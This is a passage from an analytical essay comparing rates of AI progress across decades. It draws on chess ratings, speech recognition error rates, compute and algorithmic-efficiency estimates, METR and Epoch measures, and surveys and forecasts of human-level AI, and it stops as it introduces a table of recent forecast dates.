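The table gives two series of Elo ratings. The first, which is approximate, covers the best chess machine of any kind. The second covers the best program on an ordinary computer and comes from a list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association has kept since 1984.

| Year | Best machine | Gain in ten years | Best on an ordinary computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,400 | – | – | – |
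| 1980 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,631 (in 1984) | – |
| 1990 | 2,600 | 600 | 2,138 | 507 (in six years) |
| 2000 | 2,700 | 100 | 2,607 | 469 |
| 2010 | 3,230 | 530 | 3,227 | 620 |
| 2020 | 3,560 | 330 | 3,558 | 331 |

The 1970 figure comes from a ChessBase article by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote champion checkers and chess programs, and the 1980 figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). The best machine of 1990 was Deep Thought, which used custom chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that it rated above 2,650 over 25 games in 1988, but its official American rating two years later was about 100 points lower. For 2000 the table uses Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, which *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts at just over 2,700 in 1997. The 2020 figure is from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range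 in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020). Most lists still put the leading programs at around 3,600 or a little higher, although Schaeffer writes "almost 4000".

Chess is the best evidence so far that AI progressed fastest in the 1980s. The best machine's rating rose about 600 points during the decade, enough to score about 97 percent against the best machine of 1980. According to the slides *Chess and Informatics*, a program first earned a master's rating in 1981, and machines were beating grandmasters by 1988. On ordinary computers, ratings rose about 85 points a year from 1984 to 1990, faster than in any later decade.

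But the 1970s did equally well, and the 2000s nearly so. The early ratings come from different groups of opponents, and Elo ratings are strictly comparable only within one group, so these ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points, which is enough to change which decade leads. The figure for the 1990s is low partly because IBM retired Deep Blue after its 1997 victory and nobody built a comparable machine. The Swedish list, which avoids these problems from 1984 on, shows steady progress. AI Impacts found that the largest jump in it, in 2008, was worth four years of ordinary progress. Part of that jump came from the faster computers that the association began using for its tests at the same time.

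In Go, the fastest progress came much later. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number a program needs against a strong human measures its weakness. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes an astrophysicist who said in 1997 that it might take a computer a hundred years or more to beat people. In 2013 a program still needed four extra stones to beat a retired Japanese champion. In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world without extra stones.

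### Speech recognition

The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it gets wrong. The mid-1990s survey that reported a fivefold fall in a decade covered several tests, mostly of people reading aloud. IBM has published figures for telephone conversations, which are much harder to recognise because people mumble and interrupt each other. The last column of the table converts each fall to a rate per ten years.

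| Period | Word error rate | Fall per ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | Several tests | More than 5-fold |
| 1995 to 2004 | 43% to 15.2% | 3.2-fold |
| 2004 to 2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 1.8-fold |
| 2015 to 2017 | 8.0% to 5.5% | 6.5-fold |

The decade from the mid-1980s again shows fast progress. Error rates fell faster with deep learning, but IBM's figures show that pace for only two years. It could not have lasted ten, because professional transcribers get 5 or 6 percent of the words in such conversations wrong, so by 2017 there was little left to gain on this test.

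The comparison between reading aloud and conversation is also unreliable. Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx system at Carnegie Mellon, one of the best of the late 1980s, had a vocabulary of 997 words. When any word could follow any other, it got 29 percent of words wrong. With the same speakers, it got only 4 percent wrong when the rules of the task left about 20 likely words at each point. An error rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the test was. Researchers also moved to harder tests as soon as the old ones became easy, so a long series of error rates understates progress.

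### Why equal steps need not be equal progress

A player rated d Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead gives the same expected score at any level. But the practical effect of a gain depends on the starting rating. A program that rises from 1,400 to 2,000 goes from losing to club players to beating most of them, while one that rises from 2,900 to 3,500 was already beating every human player.

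Equal improvements in error rates can also differ in practical value. Suppose one speech recogniser halves its error rate from 40 percent to 20, and another from 4 percent to 2. In a 1,000-word letter, the first still leaves 200 corrections, so most people would rather type, while the second leaves 20, few enough that many people would start dictating. Grace makes the same point about translation, where a gain of one percentage point is arguably worth much more at 90 percent accuracy than at 30.

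She adds that when progress slows by one measure, it is always speeding up by some other. If a chess program's speed doubles again and again, the number of positions it examines rises exponentially, while its Elo rating rises in roughly equal steps. Whether AI improved fastest in the 1980s therefore depends on the scale as well as the task, and people who claim it did rarely specify either.

### The measures of the 2020s

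Chess ratings don't measure ability in translation or programming, so two research organisations have built broader measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to those times.

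| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 after 13 months, so the rise has continued at about the new rate. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the 17-point gain doesn't mean that Astra is 11 percent more capable than GPT-5.

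METR's figures also show faster growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days since 2019. At the 89-day rate, the time horizon grows 17-fold in a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate. Later estimates are less extreme. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time.

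In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The shorter horizons in the table predate that correction. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for 12 hours, because it fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks have clear instructions and results that METR can score, which much ordinary work lacks.

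Neither measure can be used to rank the 1980s. No program of that decade could have read METR's instructions, so the score would be zero in both 1980 and 1990, and a growth rate can't be calculated from two zeros. The choice of tasks also favours the present. A capabilities index built in 1985 would probably have included chess, configuring computers and choosing antibiotics, and it would have risen quickly.

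These measures can compare 2024–26 with the few years before, and both show that progress sped up. They also show breadth, which the older records can't. Deep Thought improved only at chess, while one language model now takes all the tests in Epoch's index. The chess and speech results leave a reasonable case that the 1980s saw the fastest progress on single tasks, but the 2020s are far ahead in the range of things machines can do, and imprecise measurement is unlikely to change that.

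### Dividing the credit

The inheritance reading attributes the gains since the 1980s mainly to computing power and data, with the methods largely unchanged. People who study the question usually start from an identity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains a new model with 100 times as much compute as the old one, using methods that need only a tenth of the compute for the same result. The new model's effective compute is 100 × 10 = 1,000 times the old one's. Of those three factors of ten, two came from compute and one from methods, so compute accounts for two thirds of the gain on this scale. More training data usually counts as compute in this calculation, since processing it takes more compute.

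Each tenfold increase in computing power lets a chess program look only a little further ahead, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that this adds 242 Elo points to its rating. They found that computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in chess programs' ratings since 1957. In the other four fields they studied, which included weather forecasting and oil exploration, the share was between 49 and 94 percent.

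The 88 percent figure probably understates the contribution of better methods. Programs and computers both improved steadily over the same years, so a statistical analysis can't easily separate their effects, and much of the gain from better methods may appear to come from faster machines. Grace, using other evidence, attributes only about half of the progress in chess to hardware. She also describes an older calculation that attributed all the gains between 1978 and 1989 to hardware, but she finds it implausible that software improved almost not at all over those eleven years, as the calculation would require.

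A cleaner way is to run an old program on a new computer. The post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with two versions of the program Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer became 8 times faster in those years, but the old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Effective compute therefore rose 8 × 32 = 256 times, or eight doublings. Three came from hardware and five from methods, so methods account for about 60 percent of the progress. The post's own estimate, based on Elo points, is 50 to 70 percent.

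Thompson and colleagues cite a more striking test of the same kind. A modern chess program running on a 1994 home computer would have played as well as Kasparov, whom Deep Blue needed special chips to beat. The improvements that made this possible came after the 1980s. One of the latest was a small neural network, trained by backpropagation, that Stockfish added in 2020 to judge positions.

### Computing power before and after 2010

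Moravec wrote that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful for the money between 1960 and 1990, but that most AI programs ran on about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout. Laboratories bought cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. In the 1970s they shared computers that cost far more than most groups could now afford. The price of 1 MIPS fell to $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the middle of the decade, and $1,000 by 1990. After that prices had little further to fall, so each researcher's machine became faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec made an exception for chess, where manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity.

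If he is right, the fast progress of chess in the 1980s is a poor guide to the rest of AI, which had much less powerful computers. His account also explains why machine learning spread slowly. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they used feature detectors designed by people. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples followed when computers reached about 100 MIPS.

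But his claim is too broad. IBM's speech group used mainframes, and some AI researchers had access to parallel supercomputers before 1990. Many others worked on expert systems, which needed more rules rather than faster machines. *AI Generations* (2025) goes further, arguing that algorithms were the limiting factor in the early decades and computing power was secondary. That fits expert systems better than neural networks, and the paper gives no measurements to settle the question.

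Measurements of training compute point to a break around 2010. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the arithmetic used to train 123 notable systems:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | About 50-fold |
| 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | About 2 million-fold |

The second row leaves out the largest models. From late 2015, companies trained a few systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, and the compute for these doubled about every 10 months. The first row is based on only 19 systems, and its true doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months.

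Even so, at that rate training compute would have grown about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, a period when Moravec thought computing power was flat. The two accounts differ partly because Sevilla and colleagues chose systems that became famous, which were more likely to come from people with good computers or the patience to run one for days, while Moravec was describing the machine on a typical researcher's desk.

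Jeff Dean writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and a rough check suggests he is about right. By a count of operations, training AlexNet in 2012 took several million times as much arithmetic as training LeCun's digit network in 1989, and both runs lasted less than a week. Ordinary processors could not have supplied that increase. If they doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have been about 4,000 times faster in 2008 than in 1990. Dean cites a 2008 study in which a graphics processor ran some learning programs up to 72.6 times faster than an ordinary one. Multiplied together, the two gains come to nearly 300,000, and the total would have reached a million around 2011. Part of the delay was therefore the time it took people to try graphics processors, which were designed for video games.

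### How fast methods improved

Grace collected evidence on six kinds of problem and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

| Area | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5 to 15 percent a year in recent competitions |
| Game playing | About 50 Elo points a year in chess, one stone a year in Go |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades |
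| Physics simulations | About half from hardware, half from software |
| Scheduling and planning (operations research) | Speed on some problems roughly doubled every year, on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

Improvement was mostly gradual, and nothing in her summary marks the 1980s as special. But she considered her estimates optimistic, because people measure things that are improving and write about the largest gains. Most of her data on methods also begins after 1985, and only two of the six areas are clearly AI.

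Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, avoided some of this bias by reviewing 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route, and dated every improvement. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first solution, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them for new purposes. The best decade was the 1970s, when researchers found the first solutions to 23 problems and improved about a third of existing families. Both rates fell afterwards. Few of these algorithms belong to AI, so this is only indirect evidence about AI, but it fits badly with the idea that computer science in general peaked in the 1980s.

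For neural networks, the best early estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained a series of published image networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012. A chip that doubled in speed every two years would have improved only about 11-fold over the same period. This result is hard to reconcile with the inheritance reading, because the improvement came entirely from methods and entirely after 2012.

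Language models seem to have improved even faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., with Epoch AI, 2024) compared hundreds of models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The compute used in training grew roughly 10 million-fold over about the same period. Under the identity, compute accounts for about 62 percent of the improvement and methods for 38 percent.

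### Methods that work better on bigger computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold product of their separate gains, because the effects of several overlapped. Even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

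In experiments with models of different sizes, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, and extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave a factor of 352.

The only other large gain came from a better way to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra compute into bigger models. Under their formula, 100 times the compute would go to a model about 29 times bigger, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, which in this case means about 10-fold each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Including smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The two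 large gains account for 88 percent of it, again measured in factors of ten.

The estimate is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023, so a small error in the trend would become very large when extrapolated to that size. Few people have tried to optimize large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their total also falls short of Ho's by a factor of 6.5, which better training data might explain.

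If the result is roughly right, credit can't be divided between compute and methods as neatly as the identity suggests. A laboratory with a small budget in 2023 got perhaps a 20-fold gain from a decade of new methods, while one with a very large budget got a gain in the thousands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the identity treats efficiency as a single number, which researchers usually find by measuring the total improvement and subtracting the part due to compute. When a method works only at scale, that remainder depends on how much compute people had. It also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever larger transformers gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

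This partly supports the inheritance reading, because most of the gain from newer methods would not have appeared without the growth in computing power. Someone who invented the transformer in 1989 might well have tested it, found no benefit, and moved on. But it also weakens that reading, because the large computers of the 2020s would have been much less useful with the networks of the 1980s. The transformer, which gained most from the added compute, was published in 2017, and the method it beat was published in 1997.

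### Rerunning old methods

Almost nobody has tried running a method from 1989 on a modern computer. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, did it on a small scale in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He rebuilt LeCun's digit network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, while the original took three days. His version misread about 4 percent of new digits, close to the original's 5 percent.

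He then changed the training, using methods such as Adam and dropout, but kept the same digits and network size. The error rate fell to about 1.6 percent. With the old method, using seven times as many digits reduced the error rate only to about 3 percent. On this task newer methods mattered more than extra data, and a faster computer alone only saved time. The result might be different for a task as large as ImageNet, where a network that small could not do well however much it was tuned.

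Other reruns have found less progress in recent research. Matthew Hutson reported several for Science in *Core progress in AI has stalled in some fields* (2020). A group at MIT compared 81 methods for shrinking neural networks and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. A review of search-engine research found that the best result on a standard test dated from 2009. Researchers reproduced seven neural networks for recommending films and products, and six did no better than simple older methods once those were properly tuned. In one branch of image retrieval, accuracy had hardly improved since 2006.

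The cause seems to be ordinary bias. Inventors of a new method spend weeks finding its best settings, then compare it with an old method set up as published. In these fields the inheritance reading may be right, since old ideas would have done as well with more careful tuning. The bias also means that lists of discoveries from the 2010s probably include some that weren't improvements. The gains in image recognition and language are harder to explain this way. Hernandez and Brown measured the image recognition gains by retraining the networks, and Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTMs and transformers in the same way and still found that the transformer pulled ahead.

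## What researchers estimated and forecast

Few tasks have scores going back decades, but people who have worked on a subject for that long can judge how far it has come. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began collecting such judgements in 2012. After he gave a talk on probability at the main AI conference in 1991, a listener asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012 probability was standard in the field, and Hanson wondered how much closer AI had come to human abilities.

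### Hanson's informal survey

Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past twenty years. He meant the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. His own answer for work related to probability was 5 to 10 percent, and a few veterans at the same conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he added answers from people he met at other events, including these:

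| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
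| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Reasoning with constraints | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large datasets | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | – |

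The exception was constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling. Boi Faltings and Kautz both said programs had already matched or beaten people at it twenty years earlier.

Nobody in 2012 had noticed a change of pace. Only three people commented on the pace from mid-2015 on, but all of them said that progress had sped up, and dated the change to about 2011 or later. That fits the arrival of deep learning.

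Hanson saw no acceleration over the twenty years to 2012. Over thirty years, he thought it fair to say that progress had slowed, because Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks "was such a big advance". This is the most direct testimony that AI advanced faster in the 1980s than afterwards, but it is one researcher's opinion of the area he was working in at the time, and it depends on a single book. It is also better evidence of progress in ideas than of rapid improvement in programs, because Hanson was praising a set of methods and did not claim that programs had been improving quickly. The answers he collected from others can't confirm his view, because he asked them about the previous twenty years, and the earliest of those periods began in 1992.

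Hanson turned the percentages into a forecast by assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. If 5 percent of the distance takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380. An answer of 10 percent leaves 180. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the calculation to about 15 of his respondents and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which is the 380 years implied by an answer of 5 percent in 2012, less the eight years that had passed.

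Researchers gave much earlier dates when asked directly. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, just as Hanson was starting. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

### A larger survey with a shorter wait

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a version of Hanson's question. It asked them to consider where their area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to match people at the tasks it studies, and then to estimate how much of the way from the first point to the last it had come. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those from people who said their area had already reached human level.

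| Time in the area | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Sixty-seven percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first, and 10 percent said it had been slower.

Newcomers and veterans may have differed because most of the progress was recent. Someone who started in 2012 had seen only the deep learning years, while someone who started in 1990 was averaging those years with a long stretch of slower ones. If so, both groups were describing the same history accurately.

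Newcomers may also have been too enthusiastic, and the calculation magnifies any such bias. Suppose two people, one with 5 years' experience and one with 20, both say that their area has come 20 percent of the way. The first answer implies that the whole distance takes 25 years, with 16 remaining in 2020. The second implies 100 years, with 76 remaining. People who chose a plausible-sounding percentage without thinking hard about how long they had worked would therefore produce a gap like the one in the table, even if they all held the same view of the field.

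Hanson thinks the veterans are more reliable. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that people who have seen many problems and techniques can list the simplifying assumptions behind a success such as AlphaGo, while others conclude that machines are almost there. He has a point about difficulty, but much of a veteran's experience in 2016 was with methods that deep learning had just replaced, so it was a poor guide to how fast the new methods would improve.

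Experience can't explain the whole difference between the surveys, because the eight veterans' answers still implied a wait of 142 years, far below Hanson's 372. His respondents were people he happened to meet, and they included some in analogy and knowledge representation, which no one in the 2016 survey named as their area. With eight veterans in one survey and about 15 people in the other, a few different answers could also have moved either median by decades.

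None of this shows how the 1980s compare with other decades. A respondent in 2016 needed 27 years in one area to have seen any of that decade, and only eight had 20 or more. The surveys are evidence that progress was speeding up in the 2010s, and AI Impacts has continued to find the same thing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 56 percent of respondents in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023 said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

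### The objection to a straight line

Both calculations assume that progress follows a straight line. If someone invests $1,000 at 10 percent a year to reach $1 million, the account holds nearly $100,000 after 48 years, about a tenth of the target. A straight-line extrapolation puts the remaining time at more than 400 years, but at 10 percent a year it is about 24.

Critics of Hanson's method have made a similar argument about computing power. The amount available to AI researchers grew roughly 1,000-fold in the twenty years that his first respondents were judging. If the same growth continued for another 372 years, researchers would have about 10⁵⁶ times as much. The critics estimate that this is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human brains, so they find it hard to believe that AI would need it. They conclude that equal steps in the experts' percentages don't take equal time,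 and that the last 90 percent could go much faster than the first 10.

The argument is weaker if progress is limited more by ideas than by computers, since more hardware can't make up for a missing method. But it does explain why researchers predict shorter timelines when they are asked the same question in later years. In 2016, the median projection was 2056. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, it was 2042, or 19 years away.

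We can also check some of Hanson's cases against what happened, most clearly language. Cardie's 20 percent in 2013 implies human-level ability around 2093, and Kautz's 10 percent in 2016 implies about 2196. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge language models' output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Success meant minimally sufficient quality, a lower standard than matching a good professional. Even so, progress since 2013 seems to have covered more than another 10 or 20 percent of the way to human-level ability.

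Mertens and colleagues also found that the models improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. Hanson argued in 2019 that most innovation consists of many small steps, so AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. He seems to have been right that progress would come in small steps, but they came much faster than his survey suggested.

Progress on analogy is harder to judge. In the 1980s Mitchell helped write a program that solved puzzles such as what "ijk" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". In an informal trial a few years ago, an OpenAI language model gave the expected answer to nine out of ten such puzzles. It failed the one that changed "a" to "ab" and asked about "z", answering "zb" when the intended answer was presumably "zy". Her 5 percent implied a wait until 2392, which now looks far too long for the puzzles. But people also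 use analogies to understand unfamiliar situations, and ten puzzles about letters are weak evidence of that ability.

The low estimates for robotics have held up better. In the 2023 survey, researchers were still predicting when machines would be able to fold laundry, and most expected it within ten years.

### What earlier researchers expected

Hanson's respondents were cautious partly because the field had a reputation for bad predictions, some of which its founders had earned. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, setting off explosive progress in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

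Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Muehlhauser (2016), who was advising a grant-making foundation on AI forecasts, checked the original sources. Simon claimed in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he was discussing which jobs people would keep because machines had less of an advantage in them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and others who had dealt with the reporter accused him of inventing quotations. McCarthy's estimate in 1977 was 5 to 500 years.

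The forecasts in the earliest known survey were also more cautious than the famous quotations. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The 20-year forecasts had failed by 1992. The 20-to-50-year forecasts ran out in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and few people would say ChatGPT had reached that level. So a majority of respondents were too optimistic, though the largest group was right.

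Some people were right about the obstacles. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect much "in the way of spectacular results" from neural networks within a decade or two. He pointed out that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons, while the brain had billions. But he was too hopeful about programs that search using rules of thumb, from which he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the symbolic methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser found his critique largely correct and noted that AI researchers had hardly answered it.

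Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something they might soon build. A collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power. He concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow systems. If researchers in the 1980s had been seeing unusually fast progress toward general intelligence, we would expect more of them to have predicted that it would arrive.

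Minsky and Schank, two of the most prominent researchers, thought the opposite. Fortune reported in 1984 that they considered the expert systems of the day to be mostly 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Somers wrote almost the same thing about deep learning in 2017, except that the old ideas he described came from the 1980s.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was also unimpressed at the end of the decade. In *AI: great expectations*, Brooks (1988) told readers of a manufacturing magazine that expert systems had entered their bust and that neural networks were the new fashion. He wrote that neural networks had gained "a few technical improvements" since the early 1960s, along with much faster computers. The backpropagation paper was two years old by then. That a leading researcher dismissed it so briefly suggests its importance was far from obvious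 to others in the field at the time.

Brooks used two old predictions as examples of hype. Edmund Berkeley wrote in 1949 that computers would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and by Brooks's account Widrow predicted in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming them. When Brooks republished the essay in 2025, he agreed that computers now take dictation and translate, and that people get programs by talking to neural networks. He also admitted that he had exaggerated what Widrow said. But he still thinks both predictions were unjustified at the time. Widrow was planning a machine with 1,500 weights, and today's language models have more than a billion times as many.

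### Whether to discount present forecasts

People often cite this history as a reason to expect later dates than AI researchers give. In 2019 Hanson said the current boom looked from the outside like earlier ones, when people were also amazed by the latest demonstrations.

The history is weak evidence for such a rule. Muehlhauser's findings show only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when prominent researchers expected human-level AI soon, and the most quoted of them may not have been typical. The disappointment of the 1980s was about sales and usefulness, so we can learn little from it about forecasts of general ability.

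Most recent forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks were too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, about many possible developments, including a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts in the subject 8.6 percent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

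Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from 2025, including his own, with later results. He had expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most other forecasters expected less. The best system reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also predicted a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but the best score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

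Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed something between it and the older trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, every doubling is an equal step, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

The forecast for research mathematics may turn out to be the furthest off. In 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a mathematics foundation offered $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed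 the proof, and doing so could take years. If it is correct, it came about 24 years earlier than the researchers expected.

A panel of specialists asked in 2025 did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

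Forecasters even misjudged how soon AI would match them. In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to equal the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters on one set of questions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, for the first time.

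The pattern has exceptions. *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within three years, predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Todd thinks that heads of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says they were right.

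Todd's list is one person's selection, and much of it is benchmarks, which companies work hard to beat. A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about when AI will do most people's jobs. So the recent record is a good reason not to discount expert panels' forecasts of test scores, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, which nobody can check yet.

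### The latest dates, and what they refer to

AI Impacts has asked researchers for such dates four times, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reach a 50 percent chance.

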